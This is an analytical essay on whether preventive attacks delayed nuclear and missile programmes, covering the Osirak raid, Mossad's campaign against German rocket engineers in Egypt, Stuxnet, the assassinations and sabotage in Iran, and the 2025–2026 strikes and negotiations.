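Much of the spread in the estimates comes from different assumptions about the blanket and the fuel. If the reactor had started in 1982 and nobody had interfered, Iraq would have had 8 kilograms, the IAEA's threshold for plutonium, by 1983 on Israel's estimate, by 1986 on Iraqi scientists' estimate and by 1990 on the CIA's lower figure. The US Congressional Research Service thought that one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. On most of these figures, though, the reactor's poor design would not by itself have kept Iraq from getting plutonium before the Gulf War, so the argument that Osirak was harmless depends mainly on supervision.

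The supervision would have been hard to evade. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times. Each rod was about a metre long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site every day, and the IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once more fuel had arrived. The pool was open, so anyone standing beside it could have seen a uranium blanket around the core. Producing that much plutonium would also have used up fuel so quickly that France, the only supplier, could hardly have missed it.

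Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, disagreed. In his 1981 *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, he objected that inspectors had to give notice and had limited authority, and that all the inspectors sent to Iraq since 1976 had been Soviet or Hungarian. Gruemm replied that Richter had never been to Iraq. Gruemm was defending his own department, and France was defending a sale. The CIA had neither interest, and it also thought Iraq would find it difficult to build a blanket without the inspectors or the French noticing.

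The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman made a better objection, which was that Iraq could renounce safeguards or leave the treaty. He accepted that safeguards worked as long as a government respected them. Gruemm quoted him and largely conceded the point. Detection deters a government only if it expects a penalty.

France also tried to reduce the risk by changing the reactor's fuel. In the late 1970s it developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to only about 7 per cent, which is useless as bomb material and less suited to making plutonium. Iraq refused it, and since Caramel was not yet commercially available, France shipped the original fuel in 1980. After the raid, France announced that it would supply only Caramel for any replacement reactor. Nobody can show that France would have insisted on this without the raid, but Reiter thinks it might have, because François Mitterrand, who became president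 in May 1981, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports.

### The secret programme of 1981 to 1990

Iraq's nuclear effort was in poor shape before the raid. Saddam had jailed Hussain al-Shahristani, one of its senior scientists, for suspected links to a banned party, and then Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had complained about the arrest. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the 2003 American invasion. The Arms Control Association article quotes her description of the pursuit of a weapon at this stage as "both directionless and disorganized".

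In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back from detention, and Jafar eventually ran the programme. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the work had to be secret. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors continued their twice-yearly visits to the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the team the IAEA sent in after the Gulf War, everything the agency knew about Iraq's programme came from these visits.

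Iraq also talked to France about a new reactor. According to a British telegram of December 1981, summarised in NonProArchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), the talks were slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure where they wanted the reactor and what fuel it should use. France eventually declined to rebuild. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret heavy-water reactor, but abandoned it around 1988 after only theoretical studies.

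Iraq put most of its effort into enrichment. It tried electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. It also pursued centrifuges, using technology obtained from West Germany. Progress was fitful until about 1987. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that the two methods together would have yielded enough for two bombs by 1995.

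After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The plan was to use the French uranium, together with about 14 kilograms of less enriched fuel that 50 centrifuges would bring up to weapon grade. Some UN inspectors later thought Iraq might have had a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, since Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges, made the uranium gas to feed them or finished the bomb design. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended both the crash programme and the larger one.

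### The case that the raid worked

Jeremy Tamsett made the fullest argument for the raid in 2004. He argued that it took away the plutonium route and left Iraq with enrichment, which required equipment that was hard to buy and engineering that Iraq had not mastered. Ten years after the raid, Iraq still had no bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the delay was just long enough that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the Gulf War, and the inspections and sanctions that followed stopped it from ever getting one.

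In a 1983 assessment, the CIA called the raid a significant setback that closed off Iraq's short-range options for getting bomb material, though it thought Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed. Braut-Hegghammer, who is usually cited on the other side of the debate, agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a more difficult and time-consuming route.

Reiter replies that Tamsett greatly overestimated the reactor's output and that supervision would have prevented Iraq from using it. He adds that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even with plutonium, because its scientists had not fully solved the other problems of building a weapon, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. This last point is weaker than the others, because a government with plutonium in storage would have had good reason to put more people to work on bomb design, and to do so earlier.

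### The case that it backfired

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both conclude that the raid strengthened Iraq's effort, but they disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons programme. Reiter argues that the raid may have accelerated a programme already under way, and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist", and that despite gross inefficiency Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later.

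Reiter's only source for the 1979 order is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is doubtful. Captured Iraqi records are better evidence, and they show Saddam repeatedly telling his aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. So he wanted a bomb before the raid, but Iraq had no organisation capable of building one until he created it afterwards.

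Reiter's best-known evidence is his claim that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Commentators repeated these numbers in the 2012 debate about bombing Iran, as RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (2012) shows. Reiter's sources for them are Jafar's memoir and an interview that Hamza gave to an American television programme six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

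The figures have a different meaning in the transcript, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). Hamza said that Iraq had "invested" $400 million, apparently meaning what it had paid for the French reactor and the associated Italian plants. The $10 billion was the investment in the whole secret programme, which ran for about a decade. Neither number is an annual budget, so they cannot show that Saddam multiplied nuclear spending by 25 because of the raid. Hamza also did not say in which year the staff reached 7,000.

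Hamza is also an unreliable witness. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites his claims that Iraq had 12,000 people working on a bomb within six years of the raid and that its scientists salvaged 25 kilograms of uranium from the rubble. IAEA inspectors had counted half that amount, nearly all of it in the pool of an undamaged reactor. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright, who had once written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, both former senior American officials, defended him. In the 2003 interview Hamza supported an invasion to remove Saddam, and his claim that Iraq had a huge secret programme helped the case for one.

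The other scientists had different reasons to slant their accounts. Someone who helped build an illegal weapons programme may prefer to remember it as a response to an attack. Jafar was in detention before the raid and led the work later, so he would naturally remember the raid as the turning point. Imad Khadduri, another physicist from the programme, insists that the idea of making plutonium at Osirak was "delusional" and that the weapons work began only after the raid. Reiter himself thinks the second claim probably goes too far.

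Hamza made Iraq sound more dangerous and Khadduri made it sound less so, but both say that the programme expanded greatly after the raid and that Iraq would have found it hard to cheat at Osirak. Hamza had written in 1998, however, that the Iraqis expected to manage it. Inspectors found and dismantled the secret programme after 1991, so the size of the expansion is fairly certain. It is less clear how much of it the raid caused, because Saddam was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and the Iranian revolution had increased his interest in a bomb before Israel attacked.

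### What would Iraq have done with the reactor?

Without the war of 1991, Iraq would probably have had bomb material in the mid-1990s. The raid therefore delayed an Iraqi bomb only if Iraq would otherwise have had one before about 1995, which would have required evading French and IAEA supervision. If Iraq had tried and France had caught it, Iraq would have lost its fuel supply and might then have started a secret enrichment programme, a few years later than it actually did. If Iraq had never tried, it might have made little progress for years. In either case, the raid would have brought the bomb closer. The raid would have delayed the bomb if Saddam would otherwise have used Osirak to train staff and stockpile material while building secret plants elsewhere, because it would have removed one of two routes to a bomb.

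Iraq's failure to get a bomb by 1991 does not settle the question, because the war over Kuwait stopped the program, and the raid did not cause that war. If Saddam had waited another five years to invade, the raid might now be the standard example of a preventive attack that produced a nuclear-armed enemy. Defenders of the raid can answer that delay is meant to work this way, since each extra year gives something else a chance to go wrong for the target. But a government planning an attack cannot count on such luck. Braut-Hegghammer, writing later about a possible strike on Iran, asked what the attacker would do with the time it gained.

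The best defence of the raid starts from the crash programme of 1990, which proved Ne'eman right. When Saddam wanted a bomb badly enough, he was ready to take safeguarded fuel, whatever the inspectors might report. Without the raid, Osirak could have been running for eight years by then. The French managers would have been due to leave in 1989, and Iraq might have held several loads of highly enriched uranium, as well as the Italian-built laboratories in which it could have separated plutonium. Cutting off new fuel would not have greatly threatened a leader who needed only one bomb. Reiter's argument about 1,200 rod movements covers slow, hidden diversion but does not address the danger of a sudden seizure.

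This defence is serious, but it assumes that France would have kept delivering weapon-grade fuel through the 1980s, even though it was already trying to replace that fuel with Caramel. Iraq would also have had to process intensely radioactive material quickly, under threat of attack, and finish a bomb design that a much larger staff had failed to complete. The raid also did not remove the danger of a seizure, because the French uranium that Saddam tried to turn into a bomb in 1990 had been at Tuwaitha since before Israel attacked.

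## How much time did covert sabotage and assassination buy?

Covert action in 2010 probably delayed Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by a few months. In the other cases, nobody can measure the delay. Israel's campaign of 1962 and 1963 against German rocket engineers in Egypt hit a project that was already struggling, and outsiders cannot tell what Iran lost when assassins killed its scientists. Attackers have also worked in secret because a target can more easily choose not to retaliate against a covert attack. Iran answered none of the operations described here with open war, but it learned from them how to protect its sites.

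### The rocket engineers in Egypt

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets and then paraded two new types through Cairo. The parade surprised Mossad. Egypt had too few rocket engineers of its own, so it had hired West Germans, several of whom had worked on Germany's wartime rockets. In August Mossad obtained an Egyptian document listing the materials for 900 missiles. An internal Mossad report described the reaction as "an atmosphere of near panic", a phrase the Jerusalem Post used as the title of its extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations. Israeli experts feared that Egypt meant to fit the missiles with chemical or radioactive warheads.

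Mossad also learned that the guidance systems barely worked, so Egypt could not start mass production. Isser Harel, who ran Mossad, applied the single-bottleneck argument to people instead of a building. He concluded that the project would collapse without the Germans, and he planned to kidnap or kill them.

In September 1962 his agents abducted Heinz Krug, who ran the project's purchasing company in Munich. By Bergman's account they interrogated him in Israel for months and then shot him, though other writers say he died near Munich. In November a parcel bomb injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the project's leaders, and another killed five Egyptian workers at a rocket factory. The following February, an attempt to shoot the engineer Hans Kleinwächter failed when the gun jammed. The Los Angeles Times article *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says* relays an Israeli newspaper's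 report that Yitzhak Shamir, later prime minister, ran the unit responsible.

The campaign collapsed after Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents in early 1963 for threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, a guidance expert, to make her persuade her father to come home. A court convicted them and Switzerland expelled them. The scandal was awkward for David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, who depended on West German reparations and was secretly getting German help to pay for the reactor at Dimona. Harel made things worse by leaking anti-German stories to the press, and Ben-Gurion forced him out. *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure* (Riemer and Podeh, 2026) uses Harel's press campaign to show how such leaks can fall short of their aims, have unintended effects or harm the government behind them.

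Mossad's intelligence work also suffered. The agency gave spying on Arab armies a lower priority while Harel's squads were in Europe, and its analysts had to work through 30,000 photographed pages within several weeks, according to Oren (2022) in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

### Who got the engineers to leave?

Press reports from the time contradict the common account that threats and diplomatic pressure had driven the scientists out of Egypt by the end of 1963. About 500 German scientists, engineers and technicians were working on Egyptian weapons in the autumn of 1964, according to *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. Roughly 125 of them planned to leave when their contracts ended that December, but more Germans arrived than left.

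Eugen Sänger, the best known of the rocket experts, recalled that in October 1961, before any of the violence, the West German government asked his team to come home. He did, but most of his colleagues stayed, according to JTA's *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt*.

Money seems to have worked better. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets* reports that at least 80 Germans went home within five months, apparently in 1965. It attributes the departures to inducements from the West German government and industry, Egypt's shortage of hard currency to pay salaries, and low morale after Egypt and West Germany fell out over West German ties with Israel. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left. His lawyer confirmed in JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them* that by then no German held a senior post in the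 missile programme. Egypt was still recruiting.

These reports came second-hand from Cairo, and the agency called some of them unconfirmed. They still make it hard to attribute most of the departures to the letter bombs, since those departures came a year or more after the bombing campaign ended. Fear may have made the job offers at home more attractive, but it could also keep experts in Egypt. One German expert said he would stay there because he did not think the West German authorities could protect him at home, according to JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*.

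Owen Sirrs, an American defence analyst who wrote a history of Egypt's rocket programme, gives credit to both Israeli coercion and West Germany's recall of the scientists. According to Middle East Quarterly's review, *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007), he also describes a project full of technical failures and bureaucratic incompetence. The rockets performed very badly in the 1967 war, and Egypt scrapped them. It then got Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, so even the complete failure of its own programme did not keep it from having missiles.

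Mossad's internal study, written in 1982 and released 40 years later, concluded that Israel may have exaggerated the threat. Oren reports that Mossad's historians were also unsure whether the operation had been worth it. If the guidance systems were never going to work, the campaign could not have delayed them.

### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Armed forces had used cyber attacks since the 1990s (Lewis 2012, *In Defense of Stuxnet*), but Stuxnet was the first known to have broken machinery in another country. Journalists traced it to an American and Israeli operation that began under George W. Bush in 2006 and continued under Barack Obama. Bush reportedly believed it was the only way to keep Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. On that view, the operation could succeed by persuading Israel to wait,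 even if it delayed Iran only a little.

The worm targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, which used a fragile early centrifuge, the IR-1, linked in groups called cascades. Its first version attacked the valves that let uranium gas in and out of the machines, since closing them raises the pressure inside. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was setting up its first 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades. It attacked only six cascades, which would have held 984 machines, and took over the monitoring system so that the operators would not notice. The institute suggests that such an attack could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to arouse suspicion.

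A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges by altering the devices that control the frequency of the current supplied to their motors. The frequency values in its code matched the IR-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*. Stuxnet drove the machines too fast for a short time, let them run normally for weeks, and then slowed them almost to a stop. A rotor shakes violently as it passes through certain speeds, and repeated changes in speed can wreck it. The control-room screens kept showing normal readings, so engineers had reason to blame bad parts or their own mistakes.

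The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet reached them on USB sticks and through local networks, using flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about. It infected computers at Iranian contractors whose staff could carry it inside. On most computers it did nothing except spread, because it was built to act only on one particular arrangement of industrial equipment. But it spread well beyond Natanz, and in June 2010 a security firm in Belarus found it while investigating a customer's faulty computers in Iran. Specialists in several countries then analyzed the code.

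By November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had admitted that saboteurs created "problems for a limited number of our centrifuges" (quoted in *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict).

### Lost centrifuges and a growing stockpile

The estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from IAEA inspection reports. Inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken. They thought so many failures in so short a time exceeded the usual rate for IR-1 centrifuges, which often fail, and could have resulted from Stuxnet, but they called their assessment preliminary. Nobody outside Iran has examined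 the broken machines, so the link to Stuxnet depends on the timing and on the match between its code and the plant.

American officials told journalists that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The inspection data give little support to such a large figure. If the plant had run for a full year without the 1,000 machines and its output had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about six weeks' production. But Iran took steps to maintain and increase its output while it replaced the machines. A later report by Albright's institute, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

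Iran's stock of that material rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an average gain of about 1,500 kilograms a year. The five-year total could hide a brief slowdown, however. Inspectors reported a halt to enrichment at Natanz in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, thought production might have fallen. They raised Stuxnet as a possible cause of the halt but could not confirm it.

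A shortage of materials did not stop Iran from replacing the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed. In 2011 supporters of the operation could reasonably argue that Iran was short of materials, so each broken machine mattered more than the output figures suggest. Albright's institute estimated that year that Iran could make only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. Iran had deployed about 9,000 and lost roughly 1,000 in normal running, as Iran Times reported, so losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have left enough material for only 1,000 to 4,000 more. But by the 2015 nuclear deal Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, most of them IR-1s, so it either had more material than the institute believed or found a way to buy more.

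Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. She called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as saying that Iran gained because it became more careful about protecting its sites and could progress quietly while the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

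Barzashka and Albright agree that enriched uranium kept accumulating. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the attack. Barzashka allows that growth might have been even faster, but insists that there was "no setback during that period". She is comparing Iran with its own past, but a programme can grow every month and still be behind where it would otherwise have been. Iran would probably have used its replacement centrifuges to enlarge the plant if it had not needed them to fill gaps, so some delay is likely, and a few months fits the figures better than two years. Her claim that the attack benefited Iran on balance is harder to support, because Iran had strong reasons to guard its plants anyway.

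### The effort it took

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet undermined the popular idea that cyber weapons help the weak against the strong. The attackers needed a powerful state's resources to learn the details of the plant's equipment, test the code on similar machines and get into an isolated network. They also had to limit the damage to stay hidden. The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay as judging that they achieved "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

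Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who helped to decode the worm, was more impressed. In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013), he concluded that cyber weapons work and would have a critical effect on military strategy. The two judgements are compatible. The code worked, in that it reached the machines and could damage them without alerting the operators, but it had little effect on the nuclear programme because Iran could replace an IR-1 fairly easily. A similar attack might do much more harm where the equipment takes years to replace.

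Lindsay later put less weight on Stuxnet as a single event, describing it in an abstract for a talk at the Hertie School as part of a series of campaigns over two decades. This view may be fairer to the operation's planners, who could have hoped that repeated sabotage would cause many small delays. It also makes each operation harder to assess, since nobody can isolate its effect.

### The killing of Iran's scientists

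Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four men whom Iranian or foreign officials linked to Iran's nuclear work. Bombs killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at Natanz. Gunmen on a motorcycle shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer. The morning Shahriari died, another bomb wounded the physicist Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization within three months. The fifth and most important victim, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, died in an ambush near Tehran on 27 November 2020. Western intelligence services regarded him as the head of the weapons research that Iran had halted in 2003.

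Iran blamed Israel for the killings, which Israel did not claim at the time. Israel later killed scientists openly during the bombing of June 2025, and the full title of The Conversation's *Nuclear scientists have long been targets in covert ops* (2025) describes this as bringing the policy "out of the shadows".

The growth in Iran's enriched uranium shows that the killings did not stop enrichment, but it is a poor measure of their effect because thousands of people worked on enrichment and most of the victims were not essential to it. Fakhrizadeh's knowledge would have mattered most for designing and building a weapon. American intelligence believed that Iran had stopped this work in 2003 and had not restarted it, so his death did not delay any known weapons work. It may have increased the time Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, but no public evidence shows by how much.

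Killing experts ought to slow a small programme more than a large one. Egypt depended on a few dozen experienced foreigners who could go home, and it could not easily train successors. Iran had universities and a nuclear industry with decades of experience, and Fakhrizadeh had spent much of his career building an organisation of other specialists. The killings may have frightened some people away from nuclear work and made others more committed. Iran renamed the Natanz plant after Ahmadi Roshan, but that is weak evidence of greater commitment.

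### Did sabotage push Iran to 60 per cent?

According to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, an explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant. It was one of eleven explosions at Iranian sites within a month, some of which may have been accidents. On 11 April 2021, a blast cut the power to the enrichment halls at Natanz. A centrifuge that suddenly loses power can wreck itself as it slows down. Zetter notes that early accounts reported no harm, but Iranian officials later admitted damage to the machines. Other estimates put the number of damaged centrifuges in the thousands. Most observers attributed the blast to Israel.

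Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it began within the week. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage.

The timing strongly suggests that the blackout determined when Iran made the announcement, but Iran would probably have moved to higher levels anyway. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran had been breaking the deal's limits in stages since 2019. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament rushed through a bill requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021. In February, seven weeks before the blackout, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said publicly that Iran might go to 60 per cent if it needed to.

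Iran also enriched to 60 per cent to gain leverage in negotiations. Talks on reviving the deal had just begun in Vienna, and a stock close to weapon grade gave Iran something to bargain with. If Iran had wanted only to retaliate for the blackout, it could have stopped after producing a token amount, but it went on enriching to that level for four years.

The technical step was small because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work by the time it reached 20 per cent. A blackout in the main halls at Natanz could not prevent the step, which needed only a few advanced centrifuges in a separate pilot plant there.

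The sabotage therefore gave Iran an occasion to enrich to 60 per cent and probably brought that step forward, though it is impossible to know by how much. It also made the decision easier to defend, because Iranian leaders who wanted to take the step could present it as a response to an attack. If the talks had quickly succeeded, Iran might never have taken it, and the blackout hurt the talks' chances. Even a modest acceleration matters when comparing gains and losses, because the attackers destroyed centrifuges that Iran could replace, and Iran responded by starting to build up a stock that greatly shortened its breakout time.

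### Retaliation and learning

Secrecy helped contain the conflict. Ahmadinejad could admit to Stuxnet and play down its effects in the same speech, much as Assad had called the ruins at al-Kibar an unused military building. Iran did not bomb anyone over Stuxnet, the assassinations or the blackout.

Iran seems to have retaliated in kind. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia, and Israel blamed Iran. That August a virus wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and American officials suspected Iran. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent was another way to respond without starting a war.

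By 2021 the operations were also less secret. Israeli media linked Israel to the Natanz blackout within hours, which made it harder for Iran's leaders to treat the damage as an accident. After several explosions and five murders, it was difficult for them to pretend not to know who was responsible.

Iran also learned practical lessons when sabotage was exposed. It set up a cyber defence command in November 2010, the month it admitted that Stuxnet had reached its centrifuges. It already had an agency to protect its nuclear sites against spies and saboteurs. Two months after the 2020 explosion, it said that it was building a new centrifuge plant inside a mountain near Natanz, where a planted bomb or an air strike would be less effective.

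Inspectors lost access because of the sabotage. After the April 2021 blackout, Iran restricted their visits to Natanz, citing security. In June, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras. Iran removed the cameras, suggested that the saboteurs might have hacked them, and did not let the agency install replacements until the end of the year. In the meantime, the agency could not tell how many centrifuge parts the workshop was making.

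## What have the open attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 achieved?

The bombing of June 2025 stopped uranium enrichment at every Iranian plant where inspectors knew it was taking place, which years of sabotage had not done. According to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, not even Israel claimed in October 2026 that Iran had resumed enrichment. But the attacks probably left much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium intact, and no inspector has seen it since. The wider war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 seems to have done little further damage to enrichment, at a far higher cost.

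### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Its aircraft bombed nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists, many of them in their homes.

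Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Israel's bombs could not reach it. The United States had bombs that could, and it joined the attack on 22 June. B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes, on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran had been firing missiles at Israel since the first day of the war. On 23 June it also fired at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and killed nobody there. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

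Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The attack was therefore preventive, like the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, although Iran was much closer to having bomb material than Iraq or Syria had been.

### The talks of early 2026 and the second attack

Iran and the United States held three rounds of indirect talks in early 2026, the last in Geneva on 26 February. The participants later gave very different accounts of how close they came to a deal. According to Radio Svoboda's *Уиткофф*, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said the Iranians had told him without embarrassment that they had 460 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, enough for 11 bombs. He said they refused to give up enrichment for ten years in return for energy cooperation, and that by the end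 of the second meeting he thought a fair deal was impossible.

Oman's foreign minister and mediator, Badr al-Busaidi, thought an agreement was achievable with "a little more time". In an interview relayed in Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), he said Iran had agreed to process its stockpile down to the lowest possible level, turn it irreversibly into fuel, and let inspectors in.

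The two men were partly talking about different things. Al-Busaidi was describing what would happen to the existing uranium, while Witkoff objected mainly to Iran's insistence on continuing enrichment. Iran may well have been ready to give up the stockpile but still far from accepting the American terms. Al-Busaidi also had an interest in keeping the talks going, and Witkoff was explaining a war that had already started.

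On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Al-Sharif recalls in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* that Donald Trump forecast a war of four to five weeks. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, when the two sides agreed a ceasefire, but by then they were also fighting over shipping. Iran had restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and on 13 April the United States announced a blockade of Iranian ports.

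### A memorandum that lasted three weeks

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. According to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), it called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely. Dilution mixes enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium to lower the share of uranium-235. Iran would have to enrich the uranium again to reverse it.

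The bargain gave Iran relief immediately but left dilution, the step that mattered most for non-proliferation, to a second negotiation. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Iranian outlet Tabnak's Persian version of an IAEA report of 13 November, describes the dilution clause as something to settle in a final agreement, with dilution inside Iran under the agency's supervision as one method.

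The second negotiation produced no final agreement. The memorandum broke down over who controlled the strait (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026), and Trump declared it over on 8 July. The United States had suspended its blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July (Expert, *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*). On 19 July Iran's deputy foreign minister said that Washington had stopped meeting all its commitments and that Iran was taking countermeasures. The deadline for a final agreement passed in mid-August with the two governments at an impasse (Abdalla, *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires*, 2026). The IAEA has not verified the dilution of any uranium.

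By November the uranium was an obstacle again. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) attributes that month's breakdown in talks to disagreement over the stockpile. Iran's security chief repeated that none of it would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, report that each government believed it could outlast the other. European officials, Gulf sources and former American negotiators warned them that fighting could resume before diplomacy had a chance to work.

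On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form" (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*). That same week Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to find out whether Iran's leaders were discussing a deal. No direct talks were planned, according to Ravid (2026), *Scoop*. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting (The Times of Israel, *Vance meets Gulf officials to open communication channels with Tehran*).

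### What the bombs destroyed

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, assesses that the 2025 attacks affected seven facilities that held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. It confirms that 13 other facilities were not affected. The agency does not know the condition of the remaining facility, the new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

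| Site | Purpose | Known condition |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, above-ground pilot plant | Enrichment, including to 60 per cent | Destroyed in June 2025 |
| Natanz, underground main plant | Large-scale enrichment | At least badly damaged in June 2025; damage to entrance buildings in March 2026 |
| Fordow | Enrichment inside a mountain, including to 60 per cent | At least badly damaged in June 2025 |
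| Isfahan, conversion and fuel plants | Making uranium gas and reactor fuel | Affected in June 2025; current state unverified |
| Isfahan, new enrichment plant | Enrichment | Unknown |
| Khondab, research reactor | Unfinished heavy-water reactor | Damaged in June 2025 |
| Khondab, heavy-water plant | Making heavy water | Damaged in June 2025, severely damaged in March 2026 |

In September 2025 David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet, by comparison, had destroyed perhaps 1,000. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iran also lost its conversion plant. It needs one to make fresh gas for centrifuges, and would need similar equipment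 to turn enriched gas into metal for a bomb.

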